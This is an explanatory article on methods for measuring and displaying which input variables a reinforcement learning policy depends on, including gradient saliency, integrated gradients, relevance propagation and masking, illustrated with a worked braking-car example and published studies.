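# Which state variables a learned policy depends on: measuring and displaying input importance in reinforcement learning

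## What it means for a policy to depend on a state variable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, and it learns a policy, which is a rule that turns its observations into actions. A policy may take in dozens of sensor readings or thousands of pixels. It is usually a neural network, and people cannot tell directly from its many numerical weights how it picks an action. People who build such policies therefore want to know which inputs an action depends on.

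Saying that a policy depends on a state variable can mean that a small change to the variable would change the action, that hiding the variable from the policy would change the action, or that the variable deserves part of the credit for the action when all the inputs are considered together. The same policy can depend on a variable in one of these senses but not in another.

### States, rewards and policies

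At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action.

A reward measures only the latest step. The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of all future rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

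Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, each further step of delay takes a tenth off a reward's weight.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. The value function v(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the reward as an immediate measure of performance and the value function as a long-run one. Many algorithms learn by repeatedly estimating values under the current policy and then shifting the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates.

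Some policies receive the state as a list of numbers, s = (s₁, …, sₙ). Each number is a state variable, or feature, such as a joint angle, a speed, or the fuel left in a taxi. *ReShap* (2026) points out that the policy's output depends on these features jointly rather than on any one in isolation. This joint dependence causes much of the difficulty in measuring importance. Other policies take images. In the Atari experiments in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), the policy receives two consecutive frames at a time. A single pixel seldom means much, so explanations usually mark whole regions in a heatmap called a saliency map.

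A policy may receive only partial information about the state, called an observation (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). A policy can depend only on the input it receives, so "state variable" here means one component of that input.

### Two policies that brake alike

Suppose a car has two actions, brake and drive on, and two inputs, the distance d to the nearest obstacle and a warning light w. Only two states occur. Half the time the obstacle is near (d = 4) and the light is on, and the other half it is far (d = 16) and the light is off.

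Policy A brakes with probability sigmoid(2(10 − d)), where d is the distance to the obstacle and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is one half at d = 10 and rises steeply as the obstacle gets closer. The formula does not include the light. Policy B brakes if the obstacle is closer than 10 or the light is on.

| Distance | Light | How often it occurs | Policy A | Policy B |
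|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | on | half the time | brakes | brakes |
| 16 | off | half the time | drives on | drives on |
| 4 | off | never | brakes | brakes |
| 16 | on | never | drives on | brakes |

In the two states that occur, the policies' braking probabilities differ by about six in a million. Policy A brakes with probability 0.999994 at d = 4 and 0.000006 at d = 16. Ordinary driving would almost never reveal which car was using which policy, yet only in policy B can the light cause braking. This difference appears in the last row of the table, where the input is off-distribution, meaning unlike any in the policy's training.

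Each method for measuring dependence has to detect that policy B depends on the light and that policy A does not. This is difficult because the two policies behave differently only in a state that never occurs.

(The set-up is a relative of a case that de Haan and colleagues describe, in which a car that learned by copying a human driver brakes only when a dashboard light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.)

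Trained policies can behave identically and still differ in which inputs they are most sensitive to. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) trained 100 neural networks to copy the same expert in a taxi game, each from a different random start. The taxi has to finish five jobs before its fuel runs out, and its state has ten variables. The paper constructed every state that each policy could reach and found that 82 of the 100 behaved identically. Yet ranking the inputs by sensitivity gave different orders for many of the 82, with fuel second for some and the taxi's x-coordinate second for others. Five of these policies were then tested with more jobs. With six jobs, three of the five were still certain to finish. With seven, only one was, and two had no chance.

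The split in behaviour is better evidence of an internal difference than the rankings are, because the rankings come from one of the measures whose value is in question. A variable named "done", which presumably just marks the end of an episode, comes first in every ranking in the published table. These policies also learned by imitation rather than from reward, which gave them all identical training data.

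### Explaining an action, a return or a prediction

Even when the policy and the state are fixed, an explanation can address different things. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. For the braking car, an explanation could address why it braked, why it earns the return it does, or why an estimate of that return has a certain value.

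Their example is a car that follows road signs, each of which gives a direction and a distance to the destination. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, so the direction affects the action. It doesn't affect the return, because the left and right routes to the destination are equally long. The car doesn't use the distance to steer, but an observer can use it to predict the length of the trip.

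Policy A never uses the warning light, but a value function that estimates the car's return could depend on it heavily, because the light separates near from far in every state that occurs. A saliency map of that value function would then show the light as important, and a reader who took the map for an explanation of the braking would wrongly conclude that policy A uses the light. Beechey and colleagues complain that earlier work often left unclear which of these things it was explaining.

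### One decision or a whole run of behaviour

Local importance concerns one decision in one state, while global importance concerns all the states the policy visits. In policy B, the light is redundant at d = 4, because the short distance would make the car brake anyway, but at d = 16 switching the light on would make it brake.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) gives an early example with image inputs, from a strong agent for Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. Once the agent had played a shot that its opponent could not return, the map centred on the ball. An average over both moments would have highlighted the paddle and the ball without showing when each was important.

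Local scores can be summed into a global one. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot with nine kinds of feedback, 64 numbers in all. They scored how strongly each number influenced the robot's actions at every time step, then summed the scores over the whole motion. When the robot was getting up from a fall, the direction of gravity scored highest while the body flipped over, and the joint positions scored highest while it stood. In trotting, the joint positions and the body's linear velocity alternated as the highest scorers within each stride. Over whole motions, joint positions, gravity direction, and the body's linear and angular velocity together made up about 80% of the total.

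This kind of sum depends on which states the policy visits and how often, so a variable that determines the action in one rare emergency can rank near the bottom.

### What the policy uses and what the task needs

A ranking of inputs describes one policy rather than the task. Policy B uses the light, but the task does not require it, since policy A drives just as well without it.

*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) defines precisely when a task does not need a variable. A variable is policy irrelevant in a state if, with the other variables held fixed, some single action is optimal whatever value the variable takes. If this holds in every state, the variable is irrelevant to the whole task. In the paper's 500-state taxi game, the passenger's destination is irrelevant until the passenger is in the cab, because before that the taxi only has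 to reach the passenger.

This definition does not refer to a particular trained agent, and judging relevance from one agent can give the wrong answer. Jong and Stone describe a small problem with two variables, one of them irrelevant, in which the values learned in a single run made the irrelevant variable look necessary. The run was long enough to find an optimal policy but too short to learn accurate values for the alternatives. One of their remedies was to repeat the learning 25 times and test statistically for irrelevance across the runs.

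They also mention in a footnote that duplicating a variable the task always needs makes each copy irrelevant given the other, although the pair is still relevant. The braking car is an example. In the two states that occur, distance and light carry the same information, so a policy needs at least one of them but not both. Whether the task needs the light therefore depends on what else the policy receives.

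One way to handle this is to report a range, as Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) do in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They measure a prediction model's reliance on a variable by scrambling the variable's values and dividing the new error by the old, so that 1 means no reliance and 2 means that the error doubles. They then look for the lowest and highest reliance among all the models in a chosen class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. They want this range to reflect the prediction problem more than any one analyst's choices. For the car, reliance on the light would range from none (policy A) to complete (a policy that brakes whenever the light is on and ignores the distance). The idea is harder to apply to neural networks, for which Fisher and colleagues left computing the range as an open problem.

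Some methods give credit to an input that the model never receives. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict five-year mortality from four measurements, leaving out body mass index. One method gave body mass index no credit, while another gave it some because it correlates with the inputs the model did use. Chen and colleagues defend both methods, for different purposes. Someone refused a loan needs an explanation that is true to the bank's model, whereas a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response needs one that is true to the data. Someone who asks what a policy uses also needs an explanation that is true to the model, so the light should get zero credit in policy A, however well it tracks the distance.

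Retraining a policy on fewer inputs tests which inputs the task requires. Yu and colleagues trained new policies on the top-ranked feedback alone, and these reached 94.7% of the full policies' performance at recovering from a fall, 99.1% at trotting and 93.7% at bounding. The new policies also began training from specially chosen poses, so the inputs were not the only difference. Policies trained on only the five low-ranked kinds of feedback reached 11.7% of the full policies' forward speed in trotting and 5.9% in bounding.

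Recovery from a fall was the exception. For that task, a policy without the top-ranked inputs performed about as well as the others, although training produced such a policy much less often. The top-ranked inputs were therefore not strictly necessary for the task, but they made it easier to learn.

### Reasons for asking

Ranking state variables by importance helps a robot's designers decide which ones to do without. This is useful because sensors add cost and weight, and some quantities are hard to measure outside a simulation.

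The other common motive is to catch policies that succeed for the wrong reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning agents often do this. In Pong, for instance, an agent can reach the maximum score by using the height of the opponent's paddle to place the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reports that performance drops when the opponent is hidden.

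Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a policy to choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, in a model of intensive care built from about 17,000 patient records. Within that model, the policy achieves the best possible chance of survival. An analysis of its 47 inputs showed that it relied mainly on earlier doses rather than on the patient's changing condition, which the survival figures alone would not have revealed. Gross only suggests that such a rule could fail beyond the training data.

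## How a small change in an input changes the action

The simplest way to measure dependence is to nudge one state variable, hold the others fixed and see how far the policy's output moves. For a neural network, calculus gives the answer for a very small nudge. If f(s) is one number that the network outputs in state s, the gradient saliency of variable i is

Sᵢ(s) = |∂f(s)/∂sᵢ|

A large value means a tiny change in the variable changes the output a lot. The absolute value drops the sign, so it doesn't show whether raising the variable raises or lowers the output. Software finds the derivatives for all inputs in one backward pass through the network, so the method takes little computation even for thousands of pixels. The table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input is called the Jacobian, which gives Jacobian saliency its name.

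### Choosing the output

The method came from image classification. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a survey and critique of saliency maps for game-playing agents, traces its use in deep reinforcement learning to Wang, Schaul and colleagues' *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Their network estimates the state value v(s) separately from each action's advantage, q(s, a) − v(s), which is how much the action's value exceeds the state's. They drew one saliency map from the gradient of the state value and another from the gradient of the best action's advantage.

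In the racing game Enduro, the value map marked the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly empty when the road was clear, but it marked a car directly ahead. These two frames are only an illustration, but they show that one network can produce two quite different maps of the same picture.

Many agents output only q(s, a), which combines the value of the state with the relative advantage of each action. Huber, Limmer and André warn in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) that this makes saliency maps ambiguous. For an agent trained on the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues report an average state value of about 15 and an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best actions. A map of q could therefore mostly show what makes the situation good or bad, and very little about why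 the agent prefers one action. Differentiating the gap between two action values removes the state value, which is common to both.

Policies that output probabilities raise a similar problem. Their last layer usually computes a score for each action, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. An input that raises every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities, but it still appears in the map of any single logit. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. In policy A, the car that brakes with probability sigmoid(2(10 − d)), this difference is 2(10 − d). The table gives the derivatives of four possible outputs with respect to distance.

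| Output of policy A | d = 4 | d = 10 | d = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking | −0.000012 | −0.5 | −0.000012 |
| Logit difference | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Log-probability of braking | −0.000012 | −1 | −2 |
| Log-probability of driving on | 2 | 1 | 0.000012 |

The derivative with respect to the warning light is zero in every cell, as it should be. The derivative with respect to distance at d = 4 ranges from almost zero to 2, depending on which output is differentiated.

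### Saturation

The derivative of the braking probability p with respect to the distance d is −2p(1 − p). At d = 10, where p = 0.5, the derivative is −0.5. At d = 4 it is about −0.00001, although distance alone decides that the car brakes, because the car is so close to the obstacle that a slightly different distance would barely change p. This is called saturation, which means that the input has a large effect overall but the function is flat at the point where the derivative is taken. Both states that occur in the example lie on flat stretches, and the car never visits the steep part at d = 10.

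Using the logit solves the problem here only because policy A's logit is linear in d. Inner layers of a network can saturate too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero.

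Policy B, which brakes if the obstacle is closer than 10 or the light is on, is harder still. As a strict rule it has no useful derivatives, because its output jumps and the light has only two settings. A neural network would learn a smoother function, such as a braking probability of sigmoid(2(10 − d) + 20w), with w = 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. In the far state with the light off, the derivative with respect to the light is 0.00012. In the near state with the light on, it is smaller than a trillionth. A reader could not tell from either number that switching the light on at d = 16 would make the car brake.

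### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by collecting gradients along a path instead of at one point. The user first picks a baseline s′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each variable's average by the total change in that variable:

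IGᵢ(s) = (sᵢ − s′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(s′ + α(s − s′))/∂sᵢ dα

Integrated gradients distinguish the two policies when the baseline is the far state with the light off and the input is the near state with the light on. The path between these states crosses the steep region around d = 10. For policy A, distance gets an attribution of 0.99999 and the light gets 0. For the smooth version of policy B, distance gets 0.55 and the light gets 0.45.

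In both cases the attributions add up to the change in braking probability between the baseline and the input. This is the completeness property:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(s) = f(s) − f(s′)

It also provides a check on the arithmetic, since computers replace the integral with a sum over steps. With only four steps, policy A's distance would get 1.53 instead of 1.00, and the mismatch would show that the steps were too coarse. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

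The result still depends on the baseline. If the baseline for policy A were d = 0, distance would get almost no credit at d = 4, because the car brakes at both distances. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. A robot's policy may have no such baseline, because a joint angle of zero is just another position and the robot has to act in every state.

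The attribution also depends on the path. Halfway along it, the obstacle is at distance 10 and the light is half on, which never happens. Changing the 20 in the smooth policy B to 200 would hardly change its behaviour in any of the four combinations of distance and light, but it would raise the light's attribution from 0.45 to 0.89. The difference comes entirely from off-distribution inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. This is a good reason to prefer the straight line, but the inputs along it can still be unrealistic.

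### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradient maps of images also tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over regions that seem irrelevant. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives were fluctuating over tiny distances. They changed an image by too little for a person to notice and found that the derivatives for one pixel swung sharply, while the network went on classifying the image correctly. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input n times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

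SmoothGrad(s) = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f(s + εₖ)/∂s, where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values looked best, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

SmoothGrad can help with saturation if the noise is wide enough to reach a steep region, but the averaged derivative then depends on the noise width. In the braking example, distance ranges over 12 units, so 10% noise has a standard deviation of 1.2 and 20% noise has a standard deviation of 2.4. For policy A at d = 4, the averaged derivative is about −0.0002 with 10% noise and −0.01 with 20% noise. Doubling the noise multiplies the derivative by almost 50 because a few more noisy copies of the input land near d = 10.

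Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, so they judged the results by eye, on a sample of 200 images. Smoother maps are more plausible, but they may not be more faithful. If a network really does react to scattered pixels, averaging hides a true fact about it. *SmoothGrad* leaves this possibility open, and eight years later *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the speckle comes from the model or from the method. (Training with noise also gives cleaner maps, but that changes the model instead of the explanation.)

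### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, avoid derivatives altogether. They divide up the output itself. The output neuron starts with relevance f(s), and each neuron hands its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and a connection of weight wⱼₖ to neuron k, its share of neuron k's relevance is

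Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ × aⱼwⱼₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Neuron j's relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from all the neurons it feeds. The procedure repeats layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. Under the conservation rule, every neuron passes back exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total stays the same in every layer and the inputs' relevances add up to f(s).

Bach and colleagues point out that conservation alone does not guarantee a unique or meaningful answer. For example, at d = 4 Policy A's logit difference is 20 − 2d = 12, where the constant contributes 20 and distance contributes −8. One of their formulas for linear models splits the constant equally among the inputs, so distance gets 10 − 8 = 2 and the light gets 10. The proportional formula above leaves the constant out of the division and gives all 12 to distance. Both results sum to 12 and so conserve relevance, but the first assigns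 most of it to the light, which the policy does not use.

Dividing by a small sum can also produce very large relevance shares. If a neuron with relevance 6 receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, they sum to 0.1, so the shares become 300 and −294. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) call division by small values the main drawback of current versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Their alternative avoids almost all such divisions, but it conserves relevance only up to a multiplying factor.

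The shares also depend on how a network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input. Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, a related method that measures contributions relative to a reference input, gave the two networks different attributions, while integrated gradients gave them the same ones. Giving them different attributions is a serious weakness if the aim is to learn what the actions depend on, since the two networks would act identically.

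Both methods remain in use. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends relevance propagation for auditing which state variables a network relies on, but warns that the choice of rule for each layer needs justification. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers have tracked relevance maps through an agent's training. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies DeepLIFT to a driving policy with separate commands for the left and right wheels, then merges the two sets of attributions into one map. The merged map cannot show which wheel a region of the image affects.

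### Variables with different units

A derivative is the change in output per unit of input, so its size depends on the unit. If the car measures distance in metres, the derivative of the smooth policy B with respect to the light is ten times its derivative with respect to distance in every state. If the car measured distance in kilometres instead, the distance derivative would be a thousand times larger, making it 100 times the light derivative. The change of unit would reverse the ranking of the two inputs without changing how the car drives.

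The size of a gradient depends on the units of the input, so gradients are hard to compare when a state mixes angles, speeds and forces. This problem rarely arises with images, because pixels mostly share one scale. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) ranks the inputs of a policy that controls industrial air compressors by the absolute gradient, averaged over sampled states, and finds that pressure and the short-term forecast typically dominate. The formula doesn't correct for units, so such a ranking is meaningful only if the inputs are already on comparable scales.

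One common remedy is to multiply each derivative by the variable's standard deviation or usual range. This replaces the arbitrary unit with a judgement about what counts as a typical change. The integrated gradients method similarly multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline. Converting the input, baseline and model to new units together leaves its attributions unchanged, a property that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists as affine scale invariance.

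Multiplying gradients by input values can hide inputs that matter. Smilkov and colleagues note that when gradients are multiplied by raw pixel values and black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background is never highlighted, even if the classifier depends on it.

### Gradient maps of current agents

Plain gradients are still common in 2026, often condensed into a single number. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) used them to study why sharper images help some game-playing agents more than others. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, at resolutions from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels. The standard network, Impala, unrolls its final grid of image features into one long list, while a variant called Impoola averages each feature over the grid. At their best settings, Impoola scored 28% higher than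 Impala on unseen levels.

For the shooting game Starpilot, they computed the gradients of the policy's log-probability and of its value estimate with respect to every pixel. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and counted the fraction of pixels below 0.1, so a higher fraction means a more concentrated map. For Impoola's policy maps, the fraction rose from about 0.72 at 64 × 64 to 0.82 at 112 × 112, and the pixels above the threshold clustered on the agent, nearby enemies and projectiles. For Impala's, it stayed roughly constant on unseen levels. The value maps were broad for both networks at every resolution, so the result again depended on which output's gradient was computed.

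The fraction of pixels above the threshold fell, but their number rose from roughly 1,150 to 2,260 because the larger image has about three times as many pixels. Sharper images could also concentrate a map by making outlines thinner, but Impala received the same images and showed no such trend, which counts against that explanation. Rescaling also removes the overall size of the gradients, so a saturated policy with tiny derivatives can produce a map as bright as any other. The result comes from one game, chosen partly because higher resolution helped there.

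Robotics researchers use similar scores for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, modify how the late layers of such a model combine information, without retraining it. They then measure what share of the action's gradient falls on the object the robot is supposed to handle:

share = (sum of gradient sizes over the object's pixels) / (sum over all pixels)

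The share of gradient on the right object rose on all five parts of LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test that varies the instructions, objects, positions, tasks and surroundings. The success rate of the same model, π0.5, rose on only two of them, from 6.8% to 18.8% when the task changed and from 66.2% to 67.0% when the objects' appearance changed. It fell by 0.2 to 2 percentage points on the other three, so a larger share is evidently not enough to make a robot more successful.

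Part of the reason may be how the score reduces a movement to one number. Zhao and colleagues average several planned actions and differentiate the size of that average along its current direction. A pixel that would make the arm swerve without changing this size contributes nothing to the score, even though swerving could determine whether the gripper reaches the object.

*OGAM* (2026) combines gradients with the model's attention weights and tracks how much of the result falls on each object over time, to monitor a robot while it works. *See like a Robot* (2026) checks its gradient maps against behaviour. Its policy receives the three-dimensional position of each pixel, and the gradients were largest on the target object. Removing the positions of the object and the robot lowered success on eight pick-and-place tasks. Removing the same number of positions elsewhere lowered it less, to 51.5%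 for a displaced patch and 52.5% for scattered pixels.

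## How hiding an input changes the action

Another way to find out whether an action depends on an input is to take the input away. A neural network needs a number in every input slot, so nobody can simply leave one out. Removal methods put a replacement value in the slot, run the policy again and measure how far the output moves. If f(s) is the output in state s and rᵢ is the replacement for variable i, the importance of that variable is

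Iᵢ(s) = f(s) − f(s with sᵢ replaced by rᵢ)

In the near state of the braking example, the obstacle is at d = 4 and the warning light is on. Replacing the distance with 16 lowers policy A's braking probability from 0.999994 to 0.000006, so distance scores 0.99999. Switching the light off doesn't change the probability, so the light scores 0. Both scores are right, although the gradient with respect to distance was almost zero in this state. The gradient only measures the policy's response close to d = 4, where it is nearly flat, while the replacement moves the distance beyond that flat region.

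In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 explanation methods that work by removing inputs. The methods differ in how they remove an input, which output they measure, and how they turn the results into a score. The formula above uses the simplest scoring method, removing one input at a time.

### Blurring part of the picture

With images, the obvious replacement is a grey square. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* objects that a grey square adds colour and edges of its own, and might even make a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. The paper's method blurs a small region instead. Let I be the current frame and A a copy of it under a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The mask M is a soft spot centred on one pixel, with values that fall smoothly towards 0 over a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered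 frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. If the spot lies on the ball in Pong, the blur smears the ball's pixels and leaves the policy with less exact information about its position. The score for that spot is half the squared change in the policy's logits, added up over the actions:

S_π = ½ Σₐ (ℓₐ(I) − ℓₐ(I′))²

Here ℓₐ is the logit of action a. A second map uses the change in the value estimate, S_v = ½ (v(I) − v(I′))². In the paper, one network outputs both the logits and the value, so both maps come from the same runs. The maps can differ a lot. For a trained agent in Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the policy map highlighted the ball and the paddle, while the value map highlighted the upper left corner, where the agent tunnels through the wall.

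The researchers checked the method on agents for which they knew part of the answer. They added "hint pixels" that encoded an expert player's move to the top of each frame, and trained some agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hint pixels. The two groups played indistinguishably, but the maps clearly separated them in all three games. This is good evidence that blurring can detect a strong dependence on a small, sharp feature, but weaker evidence that it can detect dependence on large or faint ones. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains, and a patch of uniform colour looks the same after blurring.

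The formula also counts changes that raise every logit equally and so leave the action probabilities unchanged. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action instead, the maps depended far more on the weights in the network's last layer. Replacing the blur with black circles had little effect on this dependence.

The method blurs only the latest frame, and these agents have a memory of earlier ones. In the Pong map where the agent's own paddle lit up and the approaching ball did not, the dim ball means that the latest frame adds little information about the ball. The paper explains that the ball moves predictably, so the agent needs little information about it from each new frame. The policy may still rely heavily on where the ball was a moment ago.

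To examine memory directly, the researchers shrank the memory vector by 1% and measured the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, but they warn that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### Masking whole objects

A blurred patch may cover half an object or parts of two. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, hide one whole object at a time. Their program finds objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them, a technique called template matching. It paints over an object with the background colour to get a new state s_o, then computes

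w = q(s, a) − q(s_o, a)

for the chosen action a. Unlike the squared blur score, w keeps its sign. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet that promises points should get a positive w, which makes it a "good" object, and a ghost that threatens the player should get a negative one.

Because q includes the value of the state, a ghost that lowers q by the same amount for every direction gets a large negative score even though it doesn't affect which way the agent turns.

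Object masking also needs a stored picture of every object that might matter. Some of Iyer and colleagues' agents receive extra input channels that mark where each type of object is. Hiding a ghost from these agents requires painting over it in the picture and also removing it from the channel that marks ghosts.

### Scoring only the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position to show the problems with two ways of scoring an input's importance by removing it. In the position, the engine Stockfish moves a bishop and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so it gets a high score if the score is based only on the change in value. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, which changes the policy as a whole, so the pawn gets a high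 score if the score counts changes to all actions.

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp(q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(q(s, b))

The specificity term, Δp = P(s, a) − P(s′, a), measures how much the chosen action's share falls when the program hides an input. If hiding an input changes all the action values by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp = 0.

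The relevance term looks at the other actions. SARFA computes their shares again without the chosen action, before (P_rem) and after (P′_rem) hiding the input, and measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σ_b P′_rem(b) ln(P′_rem(b) / P_rem(b))

K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative values and falls towards 0 as they shift. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either term is low:

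S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In this invented example, a spaceship shoots when it could also move left or right. An enemy is in its line of fire, a rock blocks the way to the right, and a counter shows the score. The left half of the table gives the action values after hiding each input.

| Hidden input | Shoot | Left | Right | Fall in value of shooting | Half the squared change | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
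| None | 5 | 3 | −1 | | | | | |
| Points counter | 1 | −1 | −5 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enemy | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Rock | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 12.5 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The score Iyer and colleagues use, the fall in the value of shooting, ranks the counter above the enemy. Half the squared change, with the three values used as logits, gives the same ranking. But SARFA gives the counter 0, because hiding it leaves the preferences among the actions unchanged. Huber and colleagues saw the same contrast in real maps, where the other methods regularly marked the in-game score but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did.

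The discount for relevance is more debatable. Suppose that without the rock, moving right would be worth 8 instead of 4. Hiding the rock would then make the ship turn right instead of shooting, so the rock is part of the reason it shoots. Δp rises to 0.83, but K falls to 0.20 and the score is 0.33, less than half the enemy's. SARFA gives lower scores to inputs that matter because they rule out an alternative action, but someone who asks why the agent did not turn right would want to see those inputs.

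The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose an agent has only two actions, whose values differ by 0.04, the average gap in Seaquest, and hiding an input reverses the gap. The chosen action's share falls from 0.51 to 0.49, and SARFA gives the input a score of 0.04. Multiplying every reward by 100 would not change the best action in any state, but it would raise the input's score to 0.98.

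A program needs extra rules for two cases that the formula does not cover. When hiding an input makes the chosen action look better, Δp is negative and the result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 (with K = 0.3 and Δp = −0.5, it is 1.5). When the hidden input is the chess piece that makes the move, the move becomes illegal, so there is no new value to compare.

### What to put in place of the input

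The results of all these methods depend on the value that replaces the hidden input. The table shows how much they depend on it in the braking car example, for policy A in the near state with the distance hidden and the light left on.

| Replacement for d = 4 | New braking probability | Score for distance | Does this input occur in driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, the far value | 0.000006 | 0.99999 | never |
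| 10, the average | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |
| 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | never |
| Random draw from all driving (4 or 16) | 0.5 on average | 0.5 | for half the draws |
| Random draw from driving with the light on (always 4) | 0.999994 | 0 | always |

The policy and the state are the same in every row, but the score ranges from 0 to almost 1. Zero is a common replacement value in work on images, but here it means that the car is touching the obstacle, which is a reason to brake.

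The methods in the last two rows average over sampled values, and Beechey and colleagues describe both as common. One draws the hidden variables from their overall distribution. The other, called conditional sampling, draws them from their distribution given the visible variables, which keeps the inputs realistic. Covert and colleagues favour conditional sampling and argue that it is the only way of removing inputs that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

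In the example, though, conditional sampling assigns distance zero importance, because the distance can be inferred from the light. It also assigns distance zero importance for policy B, so it cannot distinguish the two policies. Distinguishing them would require an input that never occurs in driving.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* warns that blurs, grey masks and background-coloured patches produce pictures the game could never generate, and that the network's output on them may not be well defined. A score may then measure the policy's reaction to a strange picture rather than to missing information. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which masking unimportant parts of an image pushed a classifier towards the answer "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. The paper calls this missingness bias and measures it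 by the overall shift in a model's predictions when inputs are masked. One could check a policy the same way by hiding random patches. If this keeps pushing the policy towards one action, the patches themselves probably cause part of the effect.

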